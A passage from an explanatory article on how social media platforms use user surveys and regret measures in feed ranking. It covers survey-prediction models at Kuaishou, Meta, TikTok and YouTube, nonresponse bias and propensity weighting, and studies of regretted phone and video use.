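Li and colleagues also report that the ratio of satisfied to dissatisfied answers rose by about 1.6%, but this follows from the first two rows. The changes are small. If 60% of answers were "Satisfied" before, a 0.929% rise would bring the share to about 60.6%, or one more satisfied answer in every 180.

The improved answers in both parts of the platform are encouraging, but the results don't show how far EASQ moved Kuaishou away from engagement, because almost every kind of engagement rose as well. The change may have helped people find videos that they both wanted and watched for longer, or some of the extra satisfaction may reflect satisfied people engaging more. Kuaishou also doesn't ask about videos that people quickly skip, so if EASQ led people to skip fewer, the two groups were rating somewhat different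 sets of videos.

Li and colleagues tested the parts of EASQ by removing them one at a time. Removing the low-rank module harmed the results most. Strengthening the preference loss improved the results up to a point and then made them worse. They attribute the decline to the main network giving too little weight to behaviour.

### Predicting from the image itself

Pinterest avoids part of the problem by asking about something visible in the post. In work there from December 2025, Kapil and colleagues use an image to predict how visually appealing people will find it.

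A model that uses only the image can score a new post before anyone has liked or shared it. It can't favour an image because that image is already popular, although it may still favour popular kinds of images if the people who rated similar ones had popular tastes. Because the score depends on the image and not on who sees it, the platform can pool different people's answers about the same image and learn more than it could from one answer.

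But such a model gives the photograph the same score for everyone. If Ines likes bare concrete and her sister likes flowered wallpaper, it can only predict something like the average of their tastes. Pinterest would need other predictions to work out who wants to see kitchens. The design is therefore better suited to predicting qualities that people broadly agree on than answers to questions such as "Was this worth your time?", which depend heavily on the viewer.

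### When a survey model mostly repeats engagement

Calling a prediction a "survey score" doesn't guarantee that it adds much to the engagement predictions. Suppose the survey model's only features are the engagement predictions already in the ranking formula, and it simply adds them up with its own weights. If the platform adds the result to the formula with a weight of s, the total is:

score = sb + (w₁ + sv₁)p₁ + (w₂ + sv₂)p₂ + …

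The first part, sb, is the same for every post, so it doesn't affect the order. The rest is the old ranking formula with different weights. The platform could have produced the same feed without a survey term by changing how much it counts a like or a reply.

Logistic regression converts the total into a probability, but two posts with the same engagement predictions will still always get the same survey prediction. For example, Ines might be equally likely to watch, like and share two videos of dogs being rescued, one real and one staged by its makers. People consistently say that staged rescue videos waste their time, but a model given only the engagement predictions can't tell the two videos apart, however many survey answers it trains on.

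New weights can still be useful, since platforms struggle to work out how much each kind of engagement should count. In Ines's example, the roof post would come first even if the model didn't account for the practical instructions. Its probability would fall from 0.60 to 0.51 and its score to 0.363, still above the referee post's 0.344. The platform would have learned from the answers that it was overvaluing replies.

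The weights can also vary from person to person. YouTube gives the example of someone who shares every video they watch, including those they rate one or two stars. Its system learns to give that person's shares little weight. A model needs enough data about each person to learn such differences.

To get beyond engagement altogether, a model needs features based on something else. Both of Meta's models include some, such as details of the content, but it is hard to know how much these features contribute. Meta's offline comparison shows that its survey model beats an old rule for guessing interests. Comparing the survey model with one trained on the same answers but restricted to engagement predictions would show how much the extra features help.

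Bakhshi and colleagues argue that their survey answers contain information that engagement doesn't. They measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and found less than 0.15 between the answers and each kind of engagement. But this is a weak test for rare actions. If people like 2% of videos, the mutual information between likes and anything else can't exceed 0.14 bits, even if the answers predict every like perfectly. They also compared the answers with each kind of engagement separately, and several kinds together may predict the answers better than any one alone.

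A model's predictions of survey answers may still depend on engagement even if the answers themselves are largely independent of it. The more independent the answers are, the more the model has to rely on features other than engagement. A model with few such features will mainly capture the part of the answers that engagement already explains, and may miss the part that made the survey worth running.

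A platform could check for this by asking people about groups of posts with nearly identical engagement predictions. If the survey model still predicts which of those posts people value, it captures something the engagement predictions miss. Otherwise, it mostly reweights those predictions.

### What a correlation of 0.2 means for one post

One platform told the workshop that its survey models typically reach a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, though Cunningham and colleagues add that better results are possible in some cases. At that correlation, the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation in answers (0.2 squared).

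Suppose Ines would call half of all candidate posts worth her time, and a model's predictions have a correlation of 0.2 with her answers. If the predictions follow a bell curve and her chance of saying yes rises steadily with them, the results would look like this:

| Posts, by the model's prediction | Share she would call worth her time |
|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 32% |
| Lower half | 42% |
| All posts | 50% |
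| Upper half | 58% |
| Highest tenth | 68% |

The model is poor at predicting Ines's answer about a single post. Even in the tenth of posts it rates most highly, she would reject almost one in three. Given one post she would say yes to and one she would say no to, the model would rank the right one first only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The same model is more useful for a whole feed. If a platform chose 50 posts at random from 500, Ines would value about 25 of them. If it chose the 50 with the highest predictions, she would value about 34. The platform still wouldn't know which 34, so it would be wrong to treat a low prediction as evidence that she dislikes a particular post or its author. Choosing the highest predictions also selects some posts that the model has overrated, which matters more as the platform gives the survey term more weight.

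Some of the weakness may come from the answers rather than the model. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes answer at random. If people were asked the same question twice and their two answers correlated at only 0.5, a model whose predictions correlated at 0.2 with a single answer would correlate at about 0.28 with their underlying opinions. That is still far too weak to predict reliably what someone thinks of one post.

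A model's average performance can also hide large differences. Several platforms said that the same model worked better for some users and some kinds of content than for others, with cats and politics as the example. A model could predict answers about cats quite well and answers about politics hardly at all. The platform might then need to run extra surveys on political posts, or give the model's predictions less weight for those posts.

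Yu and colleagues evaluate their models for TikTok using AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Their best models have AUCs between 0.77 and 0.81, while the model in Ines's example would have an AUC of 0.61. AUC and correlation aren't directly comparable, because correlation depends on how common an answer is. If only 2% of people complained about a video, a model with an AUC of 0.8 could have a correlation of about 0.16.

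A more serious problem with using AUC to judge a ranking is that a model can have a fairly high AUC without being able to rank any one person's posts. Suppose Ines says yes to 80% of posts and her brother to 30%, and both answer equally often. A model that predicts 0.8 for every post she sees and 0.3 for every post he sees would have an AUC of about 0.75, but it couldn't order either person's feed because it gives all of that person's posts the same score.

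TikTok's model could benefit from such differences between people. Yu and colleagues named language, region and device as its three most important features, which mostly describe the user. These features can help it rank videos if, say, people in one region dislike a certain kind of joke, but they can also just identify people who complain more.

Calculating AUC separately for each person and averaging the results would address this, but too few TikTok users had answered about several videos. Yu and colleagues used engagement and controls instead. They checked whether the satisfaction model ranked the videos a person had liked, shared or saved above the others that person had seen, and whether the complaint models gave higher scores to the ones the person had disliked or reported. The average AUCs were between 0.68 and 0.72, lower than the figures across all users.

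The test shows that the predictions help to order one person's videos. But the satisfaction model passes because its predictions match engagement, so the test doesn't measure whether the model is right in the important cases, where someone liked a video but would later say they hadn't wanted it. TikTok could find out by paying a small group of people to rate a few dozen videos each.

### Which results used the question the model was trained on

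Live tests avoid some of these problems because they measure what happens when the predictions change real feeds. But when a model is trained on a survey question, better answers to that same question may partly reflect quirks in how people answer it, so the table lists those results separately.

| System | Same question | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou's EASQ | "Satisfied" up 0.5% to 0.9%; "Dissatisfied" down 0.7% to 1.1% | Watch time up about 0.5%; forwards up about 2% |
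| Meta's interest-survey model | High ratings up 5.4%; low ratings down 6.84% (apparently the same question) | Engagement up 5.2%; integrity violations down 0.34% |
| TikTok's survey model | "Inappropriate" answers down 2.06% | Reports down 1.75%; dislikes down 2.57% |
| Meta's model of intent to return | None reported | Reported content down 1.36%; "not interested" presses down 2.6% |

The results in the middle column are a necessary check. If a model trained on satisfaction can't raise satisfaction in a live feed, its predictions aren't working. Meta's gains are the largest, but Meta didn't say in its announcement which survey question the ratings came from. It probably used the one about interests. If so, the 5.4% rise shows that more people said videos matched their interests, but not that more of them found the videos worth their time.

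The other measures aren't equally independent. Engagement can rise because a feed has become more satisfying or because it has become harder to stop using. Presses of "not interested" are better evidence, but Bakhshi and colleagues gave their model signs of negative feedback as features, so the model may have lowered the scores of videos that people were likely to reject even if the survey answers added little. Similarly, people who report a video on TikTok are often the kind who would call it inappropriate in a survey.

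An older Facebook test measured an outcome less closely tied to the survey question. For 15 days in 2020, the company added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and misinformation got 12% fewer views, according to internal documents that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The question didn't mention truth or accuracy, so the drop is harder to explain as a quirk of how people answer. But it doesn't show that people found their feeds more worthwhile.

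A platform could get closer to that by training a model on answers to one survey question and testing it with another. It could rank one group's videos by predicted interest, leave a control group's ranking unchanged, and ask random samples of both groups whether each video was worth their time. Meta could do this with surveys it already runs.

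## Who answers the surveys, and how far weighting can correct for it

Even if Meta tested its model with a second survey question, it would hear only from people who answer surveys. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) reports that people answered about 2% of the surveys in a large recommender system at Google. Answer rates were higher where satisfaction was higher, so the answers probably made the recommendations look better than they were.

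### Four filters

A platform can learn from Ines's opinion of a post only if she still uses the platform, the ranking shows her the post, the platform asks her about it, and she answers.

If a user's feed never includes gardening videos, surveys won't show that she would enjoy them. Surveys also miss people who have quit. If 600 of 1,000 users are satisfied and half of the other 400 leave, the satisfied share rises from 60% to 75%, although nobody's feed has improved.

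The rule for when a survey question appears can have an even larger effect. Suppose 1,000 people see a sneering video about a referee. Within two seconds, 600 swipe it away, and 10% of them would say they were satisfied. The other 400 keep watching, and 80% of them are satisfied. Kuaishou's survey leaves out quick skips, so it could reach only the 400 and would put satisfaction at 80%, when the true share among all 1,000 viewers is 38%.

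Weighting can make up for a low chance of answering, but not for a chance of zero. If nobody who swipes early gets a question, there are no answers to weight. Kuaishou could fix this by asking a small random sample of those people, as Meta does. Similarly, a platform could put a few randomly chosen posts in people's feeds, or email a survey to people who have left.

### Answers missing at random and not at random

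Statisticians call answers missing completely at random if the chance of getting one has nothing to do with people's opinions or anything else about them, as when a server fault deletes some of the replies. Answers are missing at random, a weaker condition, if the chance may depend on what the platform has recorded about people, but doesn't depend on their opinions once the platform takes those records into account:

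P(answer | opinion, records) = P(answer | records)

Answers are not missing at random if this equation fails. For example, someone who liked the video might be more likely to answer than someone with the same age, country and viewing history who didn't.

The classic evidence that ratings are not missing at random comes from LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) compared two sets of ratings of the same 1,000 songs by 5,400 users. The users gave the first set while listening to the radio, when they could rate whichever songs they chose. For the second set, which Marlin and colleagues collected in 2006, each user rated ten songs picked at random.

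Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for the randomly chosen songs. When someone had rated the same song both in the study and outside it, the two ratings mostly agreed, so the difference wasn't simply due to people rating more harshly in a study. 65% of users said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it.

Marlin and colleagues used the random ratings to estimate how likely the radio service was to have a user's rating of a song, depending on what that rating would be:

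| Rating the user would give | Chance that the service had it |
|---|---|
| 1 star | 1.4% |
| 2 stars | 1.1% |
| 3 stars | 2.7% |
| 4 stars | 6.3% |
| 5 stars | 22.5% |

A five-star rating was therefore about 16 times as likely to be in the data as a one-star rating. Yet 78% of users said they rated songs they hated "very often", compared with 94% for songs they loved. The likely explanation is that LaunchCast used people's ratings to choose their music, so they seldom heard songs they hated. The percentages in the table combine two of the filters, what the service played and what people chose to rate.

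A model that used these percentages predicted the random ratings with an average error of 0.71 stars, compared with 1.21 for a model that ignored the missing ratings. But Marlin and colleagues had estimated the percentages from random ratings by 400 other users, and this small sample improved the predictions more than a more sophisticated analysis of the biased ratings did. When the model had to learn the percentages from the ratings people chose to give, it lost much of the improvement, even when it started from the earlier estimates.

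### Weighting by hand

Inverse propensity weighting counts each answer in proportion to one divided by the estimated chance that it would be given. The "propensity" is that chance. Suppose a platform surveys 10,000 frequent users and 10,000 occasional ones:

| | Frequent users | Occasional users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly satisfied | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Chance of answering | 10% | 1% | |
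| Answers | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 |
| "Satisfied" answers | 800 | 50 | 850 |
| Weight for each answer | 10 | 100 | |
| Answers after weighting | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| "Satisfied" answers after weighting | 8,000 | 5,000 | 13,000 |

Of the people who answered, 77% are satisfied (850 out of 1,100). Weighting recovers the true figure of 65% (13,000 out of 20,000). The platform can use the same weights to train a survey-prediction model, so that an error in predicting an occasional user's answer counts ten times as much as an error in predicting a frequent user's.

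Weighting works here because the occasional users who answered are just as satisfied as those who didn't. Suppose instead that 6,500 people in a group of 10,000 are satisfied, and that 2% of them answer but only 1% of the others do. The platform gets 130 favourable answers and 35 unfavourable ones, so the survey shows 79% satisfaction when the true figure is 65%. Weighting by group can't correct this, because everyone in the group has the same weight.

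If the same thing happened within both groups in the table, with their overall answer rates still at 10% and 1%, the raw share would be 87% and the weighted share 78%. Weighting would remove the error from differences between the groups but leave 13 percentage points of error from differences within them.

### What the silent majority may think

Response rates may differ by more than a factor of two. In *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings*, Park, Cha and Rhim (2018) studied online chats between Samsung and its customers, after which 16.2% of the customers left a rating. Of those, 79.7% gave at least three stars out of five. Park and colleagues trained a neural network on the rated chats and used it to estimate that only 45.5% of the customers who left no rating would have given three stars or more. If that is right, customers who thought the chat deserved at least three stars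 were nearly four times as likely to rate it as those who didn't.

Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, found a similar pattern when they had GPT-4.1 read 8,880 support conversations at a consumer-goods firm. Satisfaction averaged 3.62 out of 5 for the 6% of conversations that customers had rated and 2.91 for all of them. Hong and Potteiger work for the company whose software produced the scores. The models in both studies could be checked only against customers who had given ratings. People contact customer service because something has gone wrong, so the gap may not be the same size for a feed.

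A Samsung customer who didn't answer the survey still left a transcript, but someone who ignores a survey under a video may have left only a few seconds of viewing. In Google's data, people who don't answer have no satisfaction score, so Christakopoulou and colleagues could show that answer rates and satisfaction rise together, but not that the same person answers more readily after a good video. Weighting could correct for the first pattern if the platform had recorded the right information about people, but it couldn't correct for the second.

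### Extreme weights

Weighting also makes estimates less stable, because a few people can count for a great deal. If someone with a one-in-10,000 chance of answering does answer, their weight is 10,000, as much as all the frequent users in the table combined.

A standard measure of this loss of precision is the number of equally weighted answers that would give an equally precise estimate. This is approximately the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. The table gives this number for the 1,100 answers above and shows two ways of limiting large weights, clipping, which sets a maximum weight, and trimming, which leaves out people whose chance of answering is very low.

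| Method | Estimated share satisfied | Equally weighted answers it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 77% | 1,100 |
| Full weights | 65% | 364 |
| Weights clipped at 50 | 70% | 643 |
| People with a chance below 2% trimmed | 80% | 1,000 |

Clipping gives a steadier estimate that is wrong by 5 points. Trimming is worse here because it discards all the occasional users, so the result describes only the frequent ones.

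Christakopoulou and colleagues trained one neural network to predict both whether a person would answer and how satisfied they would be, and used the first prediction to weight the second. Since a model could be right 98% of the time by predicting that nobody answers, they trained it on equal numbers of answered and ignored surveys, then adjusted its predictions to match the real rates. They also clipped the weights, so that people in the quarter least likely to answer counted no more than someone at the edge of that quarter, which meant the least likely of them still counted for too little.

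Even so, the weighted model seems to have helped people who rarely answer surveys. In a live test, signs of a dissatisfying experience fell most in the group with the lowest answer rates (below 0.84%). They also fell in almost every other group, but rose slightly in the group that answered most.

### Making the respondents resemble everyone else

When Meta compared its three survey questions, it weighted the answers with a different method, covariate balancing. An ordinary propensity model is trained only to predict who will answer. Bakhshi and colleagues also required the weighted respondents to match everyone surveyed on traits such as age, region, time on the platform and level of engagement. They trimmed extreme cases and checked that the remaining difference in each trait was less than a tenth of a standard deviation. For example, if the people surveyed used the app on four days a week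 on average, with a standard deviation of two days, the average for the weighted respondents would have to be between 3.8 and 4.2 days.

This check is useful because a propensity model can predict well who will answer and still leave too many young people in the sample. But the check covers only the traits Meta measured. Even if the respondents in the group where 65% became 79% matched everyone else perfectly on age, region and engagement, the estimate would still be 14 points too high.

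Meta also weights the answers to its interest survey on Reels, and says the resulting data accurately reflect real preferences. That claim is too strong, because weighting can't establish it without some information about the people who didn't answer. In the same announcement, Meta lists reducing bias in how it samples and delivers surveys as future work.

### TikTok's two models

Yu and colleagues describe how TikTok handles nonresponse in two surveys. The first asks whether people liked a video. The second asks whether a video is suitable for TikTok, and anyone who answers "no" or "only for 18+" sees a second page asking for the reason, such as sexual, hateful, violent or uninteresting content. Objecting therefore takes more effort than approving, which may discourage some people from objecting.

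TikTok trains a model on all the surveys it sends, including those people ignore, to predict who will submit an answer. One of the model's most important features is how many surveys the person has submitted before. TikTok then trains a second model to predict the survey answers, weighting each answer by one divided by the predicted chance of submission.

The table shows how this changed the model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranked positive cases above negative ones. The last two columns cover the quarter of cases in which the submission model predicted an answer was least likely.

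| Prediction | All answers: unweighted | All answers: weighted | Least likely quarter: unweighted | Least likely quarter: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes the video | 0.742 | 0.766 | 0.710 | 0.855 |
| Finds it sexual | 0.753 | 0.781 | 0.750 | 0.867 |
| Finds it inappropriate | 0.785 | 0.796 | 0.672 | 0.697 |

The gains among reluctant users are large for the first two predictions. However, everyone in the table submitted an answer, so the results can't show whether the model is right about people who never do. Even with weighting, the predictions were still inaccurate on average for the quarter of users least likely to answer. In that group, the unweighted model predicted 74% too few complaints about sexual content, and the weighted model predicted 46% too few.

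In live tests, the weighted model reduced the share of survey answers that called a video inappropriate by 3.53%, and the share that called one sexual by 1.44%. When Yu and colleagues also weighted the live answers, the share that called a video sexual fell by 3.9%. The larger drop suggests that users reluctant to answer surveys benefited more than others, but the same submission model was used to weight both the training data and the test results, so its mistakes would affect both.

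TikTok also tried to learn from the views that carried no survey, which are more than 99.99% of the total. It trained a "teacher" model to predict survey answers partly from what each user did after watching, such as sharing or reporting the video. The teacher filled in the missing answers, and TikTok trained a "student" model on the real answers and the teacher's more confident predictions. The student scores videos before users watch them, so it can't use what users do afterwards.

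This reduced "inappropriate" answers by 1.62%, dislikes by 2.27% and reports by 1.47%. Adding the submission weights cut "inappropriate" answers by a further 1.95%. The teacher model corrects for the second filter by predicting answers for views that had no survey question. But it learned how sharing and reporting relate to those answers from people who answer surveys, and the data still lacks videos that TikTok never showed.

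### When silence counts as not liking

Yu and colleagues begin their account of nonresponse with an equation for the chance that someone who sees a survey will "like" the video:

P(like | survey shown) = P(like | answered) × P(answered | survey shown)

This is correct if "like" means tapping "I like it", which is how they define it. But they also propose averaging this chance over all surveys to measure overall satisfaction, and for that purpose the equation in effect treats everyone who ignores the survey as not liking the video. If 2% of people answer and 80% of them like it, the result is 1.6%. The full equation for satisfaction has another term:

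P(like) = P(like | answered) × P(answered) + P(like | silent) × P(silent)

The survey can't measure the chance that a viewer who didn't answer liked the video, and dropping that term from the equation assumes that none of these viewers did. The score is then the share of viewers who answer multiplied by the share of respondents who like the video, so ranking on it would favour videos that prompt people to answer. A video that 60% of respondents like would score 2.4% if 4% of viewers answered, while one that 90% like would score 1.8% if 2% answered.

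TikTok avoids this mistake. Its survey-prediction model estimates what people would say if they answered, and its weights divide by the chance of answering instead of multiplying by it. In effect, this treats people who don't answer as having the same opinions as similar people who do.

*Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer model for YouTube Shorts that also avoids treating a missing survey answer as a negative one, by leaving missing answers out of the training calculation. The model separates how much someone watches, how actively they respond, and whether their response is positive or negative. The ranking score leaves out how actively they respond, because someone who responds to everything isn't showing which videos they prefer. In a 14-day test, YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment rose by 2.67%.

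The model can still be wrong about people who don't answer. The relationship between survey answers and behaviour is estimated only from those who do, so the model's predictions for everyone else rely on answers being missing at random, given the other data it uses.

### Working with causes nobody recorded

*PUID* (Li, 2026) deals with hidden causes that affect both whether people give feedback and what they say. A bad day at work, for example, might make a user less likely both to enjoy a video and to answer a question about it. Weights estimated from the platform's records will then be wrong, even if the estimation is perfect.

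A popular refinement called doubly robust estimation has the same weakness. It starts with a model's predictions for everyone, then corrects them using the weighted errors among people who answered. It works if either the predictions or the estimated chances of answering are right. Suppose a model predicts that 70% of occasional users are satisfied, but only 50% of those who answer are. If satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to answer, the method subtracts the 20-point error and gets the right figure, 50%. But if satisfied users answer twice as often as dissatisfied ones, 67% of the answers will be favourable when the true figure is 50%, and the method will correct the prediction only from 70% to 67%.

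A platform can calculate how wrong its weighted estimate could be. Suppose the weighted answers suggest that 65% of people are satisfied and 35% are dissatisfied, and the platform assumes that neither group is more than twice as likely to answer as the other. The true share of satisfied people could then be anywhere from 48% to 79%. Platforms can also use methods of this kind, called sensitivity analysis, to train a recommender to do well in the worst case within the range.

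Existing versions usually set the same limit for everybody on how much hidden causes can matter. Li sets a separate limit for each combination of user and item, assuming that hidden causes matter less where the recorded features predict well who will give feedback. Li's method did better than other methods on three datasets. It may suit feed surveys less well, because whether people answer probably depends a lot on chance, such as whether they had a hand free, which makes it harder to predict who will answer but doesn't bias the answers.

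Another approach is to look for signs of reluctance among the people who did answer. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) applies it to the 2024 American National Election Studies, in which only 33% of people approached in person and 38% of those approached online took part. The method uses respondents' ratings of the interview as a sign of how willing they were to answer. If people who disliked the interview gave different answers from those who enjoyed it, the method extrapolates that difference to people who refused.

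The correction was much larger for a question about life satisfaction than for another question in the same survey. A platform may therefore need different corrections for "worth your time" and for a question about sexual content, even when the same people answer both. It could measure reluctance by the number of surveys someone ignored before answering. This would still work only if people who never answer were like those who rarely do, but more extreme.

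### Careless answers

Some people tap an answer without reading the question, so their answers give the platform no useful information. According to *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024), careless or automated answers can invalidate a study's findings even when they make up 5% of the total.

Careless answers matter more when few people sincerely choose an option. Suppose a survey has three options and 5% of respondents tap one at random. If 65% of the others choose "I like it", the random taps lower that result only to about 63%. If 2% of the others choose a complaint, the random taps raise that result to about 3.6%, and almost half of the complaints are meaningless. Surveys about rare problems, such as TikTok's question about unsuitable videos, are therefore more vulnerable to careless answers than surveys about satisfaction.

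Weighting can amplify accidental answers. If a user who almost never answers surveys taps a button by accident while scrolling, the platform may give that tap a weight of 1,000. It would then count as much as 100 careful answers from people who answer one survey in ten.

Li and colleagues say that Kuaishou offers the answer "Uncertain" partly so that people don't have to guess. Meta varies the order of the options, so people who always tap the first one don't all push the result in the same direction, though their taps still add noise.

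### Nonresponse in experiments

Random assignment doesn't remove nonresponse bias from an experiment. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) explains that people can still choose whether to answer, and that a new feature may affect who does. Suppose 65% of people are satisfied both with and without the feature, and 2% of both satisfied and dissatisfied people in the control group answer. If the feature makes dissatisfied people scroll faster, so that only 1.5% of them answer, the satisfied share of answers rises from 65% to 71% even though satisfaction hasn't changed.

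Much smaller changes in who answers could affect the results that platforms publish. Kuaishou's EASQ raised "Satisfied" answers by 0.929% in one part of the platform. If 60% of answers were "Satisfied" before, the same rise would appear if the answer rate among people who weren't satisfied fell from 2% to about 1.95%. There is no evidence that this happened, but a platform should at least report the answer rate in each experimental group. Even equal rates wouldn't rule out a change in who answers, because more answers from satisfied people could offset fewer from dissatisfied people.

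A platform could learn more about people who don't usually answer surveys by offering a reward to a random half of the people it surveys. POPROX, a news recommender that researchers run with unpaid volunteers, may offer rewards to get more of its readers to complete surveys, according to *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025). Suppose 2% of people answer without a reward and 79% of them are satisfied, while 20% answer with one and 70% of them are satisfied. If the reward doesn't affect people's answers, and everyone who would answer without a reward would also answer with one, about 69% of the people it brought in are satisfied. The platform would then know that its usual respondents are more satisfied than people who answer only for a reward, but it still wouldn't know how satisfied the other 80% are.

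## Regret as a measure of content and of time spent

Even if everyone answered, a question about a single post couldn't show that Ines wishes she had put her phone down half an hour earlier. Some researchers therefore ask people what they regret. To regret something is to judge afterwards that one would rather have done something else, usually with some self-blame. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes outcome regret, about how things turned out, from process regret, about how one decided. Ines can regret an evening on Instagram because the videos were dull, or because she never really decided to spend the evening there.

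### Regretting a post, an hour or a visit

People can also regret different things about the same visit to an app. Ines may regret seeing one post, such as the sneering remark about the referee that put her in a bad mood. She may regret staying so long, or opening the app at all when she had a tax form to fill in, however good the feed was.

Someone can regret an hour of videos even if each one was worth watching. Suppose Ines watches 60 one-minute videos, each worth 1 point to her. With a single free minute, she could only look out of the window, which is worth half a point. If the platform asked after each video whether it was worth her time, she could truthfully say yes 60 times. But with a free hour, she could have phoned her sister, which is worth 80 points. The videos add up to 60, so she has lost 20 points without watching anything bad. She doesn't have to be impulsive for this to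 happen, because each choice to watch one more minute was reasonable.

Survey scores for single posts don't measure this loss, and reordering the videos wouldn't prevent it. If the platform subtracted an equal share of the loss from the missed phone call from each video's score, the ranking would stay the same. Ines needed a reason to stop watching, but the ranking formula only determines which video she sees next.

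### What people regretted in 34,000 screenshots

Guo and colleagues recorded a sample of the phone sessions of 17 American Android users for a week in the summer of 2024. Whenever participants opened an app during one of these sessions, they were prompted to say why, choosing from answers such as "communicate or interact with others", "browse social media" or "no specific goal". Software then took a screenshot every five seconds. From eight each evening, participants looked back through the screenshots and rated their agreement with "I feel regret about this phone use session" from 1 to 7.

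Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label what people were doing in each screenshot. The model described the screenshot, then used that description and those of the previous four screenshots to choose a category: messaging, searching, recommended content, content from followed accounts, content that others had shared, comments, or none of these. In 79% of cases, its label matched the one that two researchers had agreed on. The two researchers had matched each other 88% of the time before discussing their differences. Guo and colleagues excluded X because its recommended and followed feeds often look identical in a screenshot. That left 34,313 screenshots from 664 sessions on Instagram, Facebook, Snapchat, TikTok and Reddit.

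Across all kinds of phone use, people most regretted sessions they had started without a specific goal, followed by those they had started to browse social media. They least regretted sessions meant for getting things done. On the five social media apps, they most regretted sessions spent mainly on recommended content or comments. They regretted sessions spent on content from followed accounts less, and those spent searching or messaging least. They also regretted longer sessions more. After accounting for these factors, Guo and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in regret between the apps, though with 17 participants they could easily have missed one.

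When people opened an app to communicate, more than 60% of the screenshots showed something else, although some of those were only menus or adverts. Straying made little difference to their regret, which averaged 3.02 if they strayed and 2.87 if they only sent and read messages. When they opened an app to browse, average regret was 3.95. People could therefore regret doing what they had intended more than being sidetracked from something else.

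These patterns don't show that recommended posts cause regret. People may turn to recommended videos when they are tired or putting off work, and then regret the lost sleep or the unfinished work. One participant reported less regret about using Facebook for a deliberate break than for procrastinating. Participants could also delete sessions they wanted to keep private, which may have included some of the sessions they regretted most.

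### Staying longer than intended

In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) asked people about regret just after they closed an app. The 21 participants were aged 18 to 33 and mostly undergraduates at one university. Over seven days they rated 1,445 sessions while software logged their phone use and an $80 smartwatch recorded heart rate, movement and skin temperature.

Average regret was 3.46 out of 7. It was highest for YouTube (3.80) and TikTok (3.61) and lowest for X (2.53) and LinkedIn (1.70). The figures for TikTok, X and LinkedIn are uncertain because those three apps and three others had only 266 sessions in total. About 80% of the variation in regret was between different sessions of the same person rather than between people.

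Participants also said whether they had spent more or less time than they intended. Their answers had a correlation of 0.48 with regret and, on their own, account for about 23% of the variation in it. The session's actual length had a correlation of 0.20 and, on its own, accounts for about 4%. In a model that included both, the effect of spending more time than intended hardly changed, while the effect of session length fell by half.

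The comparison probably makes overrunning look more closely tied to regret than it is. The phone measured how long people stayed, but people reported regret and overrunning on the same form, so a bad mood could have affected both answers. Nobody recorded their intended time beforehand, so someone who regretted a session may also have decided only afterwards that they had meant to be quick. Asking people how long they plan to stay when they open the app would be a better test.

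Regret was also about 0.3 points higher between midnight and 10 a.m., after allowing for longer sessions at night. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that social media was competing with sleep. They also report more regret when people came to social media from a work app, but the estimate was uncertain enough that there may be no effect.

The researchers then tried to predict, before a session began, whether someone would regret it more than usual. A model trained on some of a person's own sessions had an average AUC of 0.73 using phone data and 0.74 with watch data added, meaning it ranked a more regretted session above a less regretted one about three times in four. For people whose data was not used in training, the AUC was only 0.54 to 0.57, barely better than chance.

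Even the higher figures may be too optimistic. Ahmed and colleagues split each person's sessions at random into training and test sets, so the model had usually trained on other sessions from the same day as the one it was predicting. Its main inputs included the day of the week and the previous day's screen time, which in a seven-day study nearly identify the date. The model may therefore have learned which days were bad for each person, which wouldn't help it predict a new day. Even on this easier test, it reached an AUC of at least 0.70 for only five of the 19 people with usable watch data.

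### Mozilla's volunteers

Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021), an older and much larger project, asked about regretted videos instead of regretted time. 37,380 people installed a browser extension that let them report any YouTube video they regretted watching. Mozilla deliberately left "regret" undefined. Between July 2020 and May 2021, volunteers reported 3,362 videos, including election conspiracy theories, gory stories and a sexual parody of *Toy Story*. Research assistants judged that about 12% of the reported videos broke YouTube's rules or shouldn't have been recommended under them.

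A self-selected sample like this can show that a problem exists and what forms it takes, but not how common it is. Only 1,662 of the volunteers reported anything, and the others may have had no regrets or may not have bothered to report them. Mozilla also used volunteers in its later audit of YouTube's feedback buttons, but it could measure the buttons' effects because it assigned people to groups at random.

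Mozilla's best-known figure, that 71% of the reports were about recommended videos, is by itself little evidence that people regret recommended videos more often than others. Mozilla also cites a YouTube executive's statement that recommendations produce at least 70% of viewing time. If people regretted recommended and other videos equally often, roughly the same share of reports would be about recommended ones.

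Comparing rates is more informative. Volunteers reported 13.9 of every 10,000 recommended videos they watched, compared with 9.6 of every 10,000 they found by searching. This comparison is fair only if they were equally ready to report both kinds, which they may not have been, since they had joined a campaign about YouTube's recommendations. The reporting rate was also 60% higher in countries where English isn't the main language, which could reflect worse recommendations or different reporting habits.

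Mozilla also concluded that harm often comes from how YouTube targets videos at someone over time, and that this harm is hard to understand by looking at single videos. One volunteer who mostly watched wilderness survival videos kept getting recommendations for far-right channels. A report about the latest recommended video records only part of what the volunteer objected to.

### Dividing the blame among posts

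To use regret about a session in ranking, a platform has to decide which posts to blame. The simplest method is to give each post the average regret of the sessions it appeared in. Suppose people regret 20% of lunchtime sessions and 50% of late-night ones, whatever they watch:

| | Lunchtime sessions | Late-night sessions | Share regretted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 80 | 20 | 26% |
| Video B | 20 | 80 | 44% |

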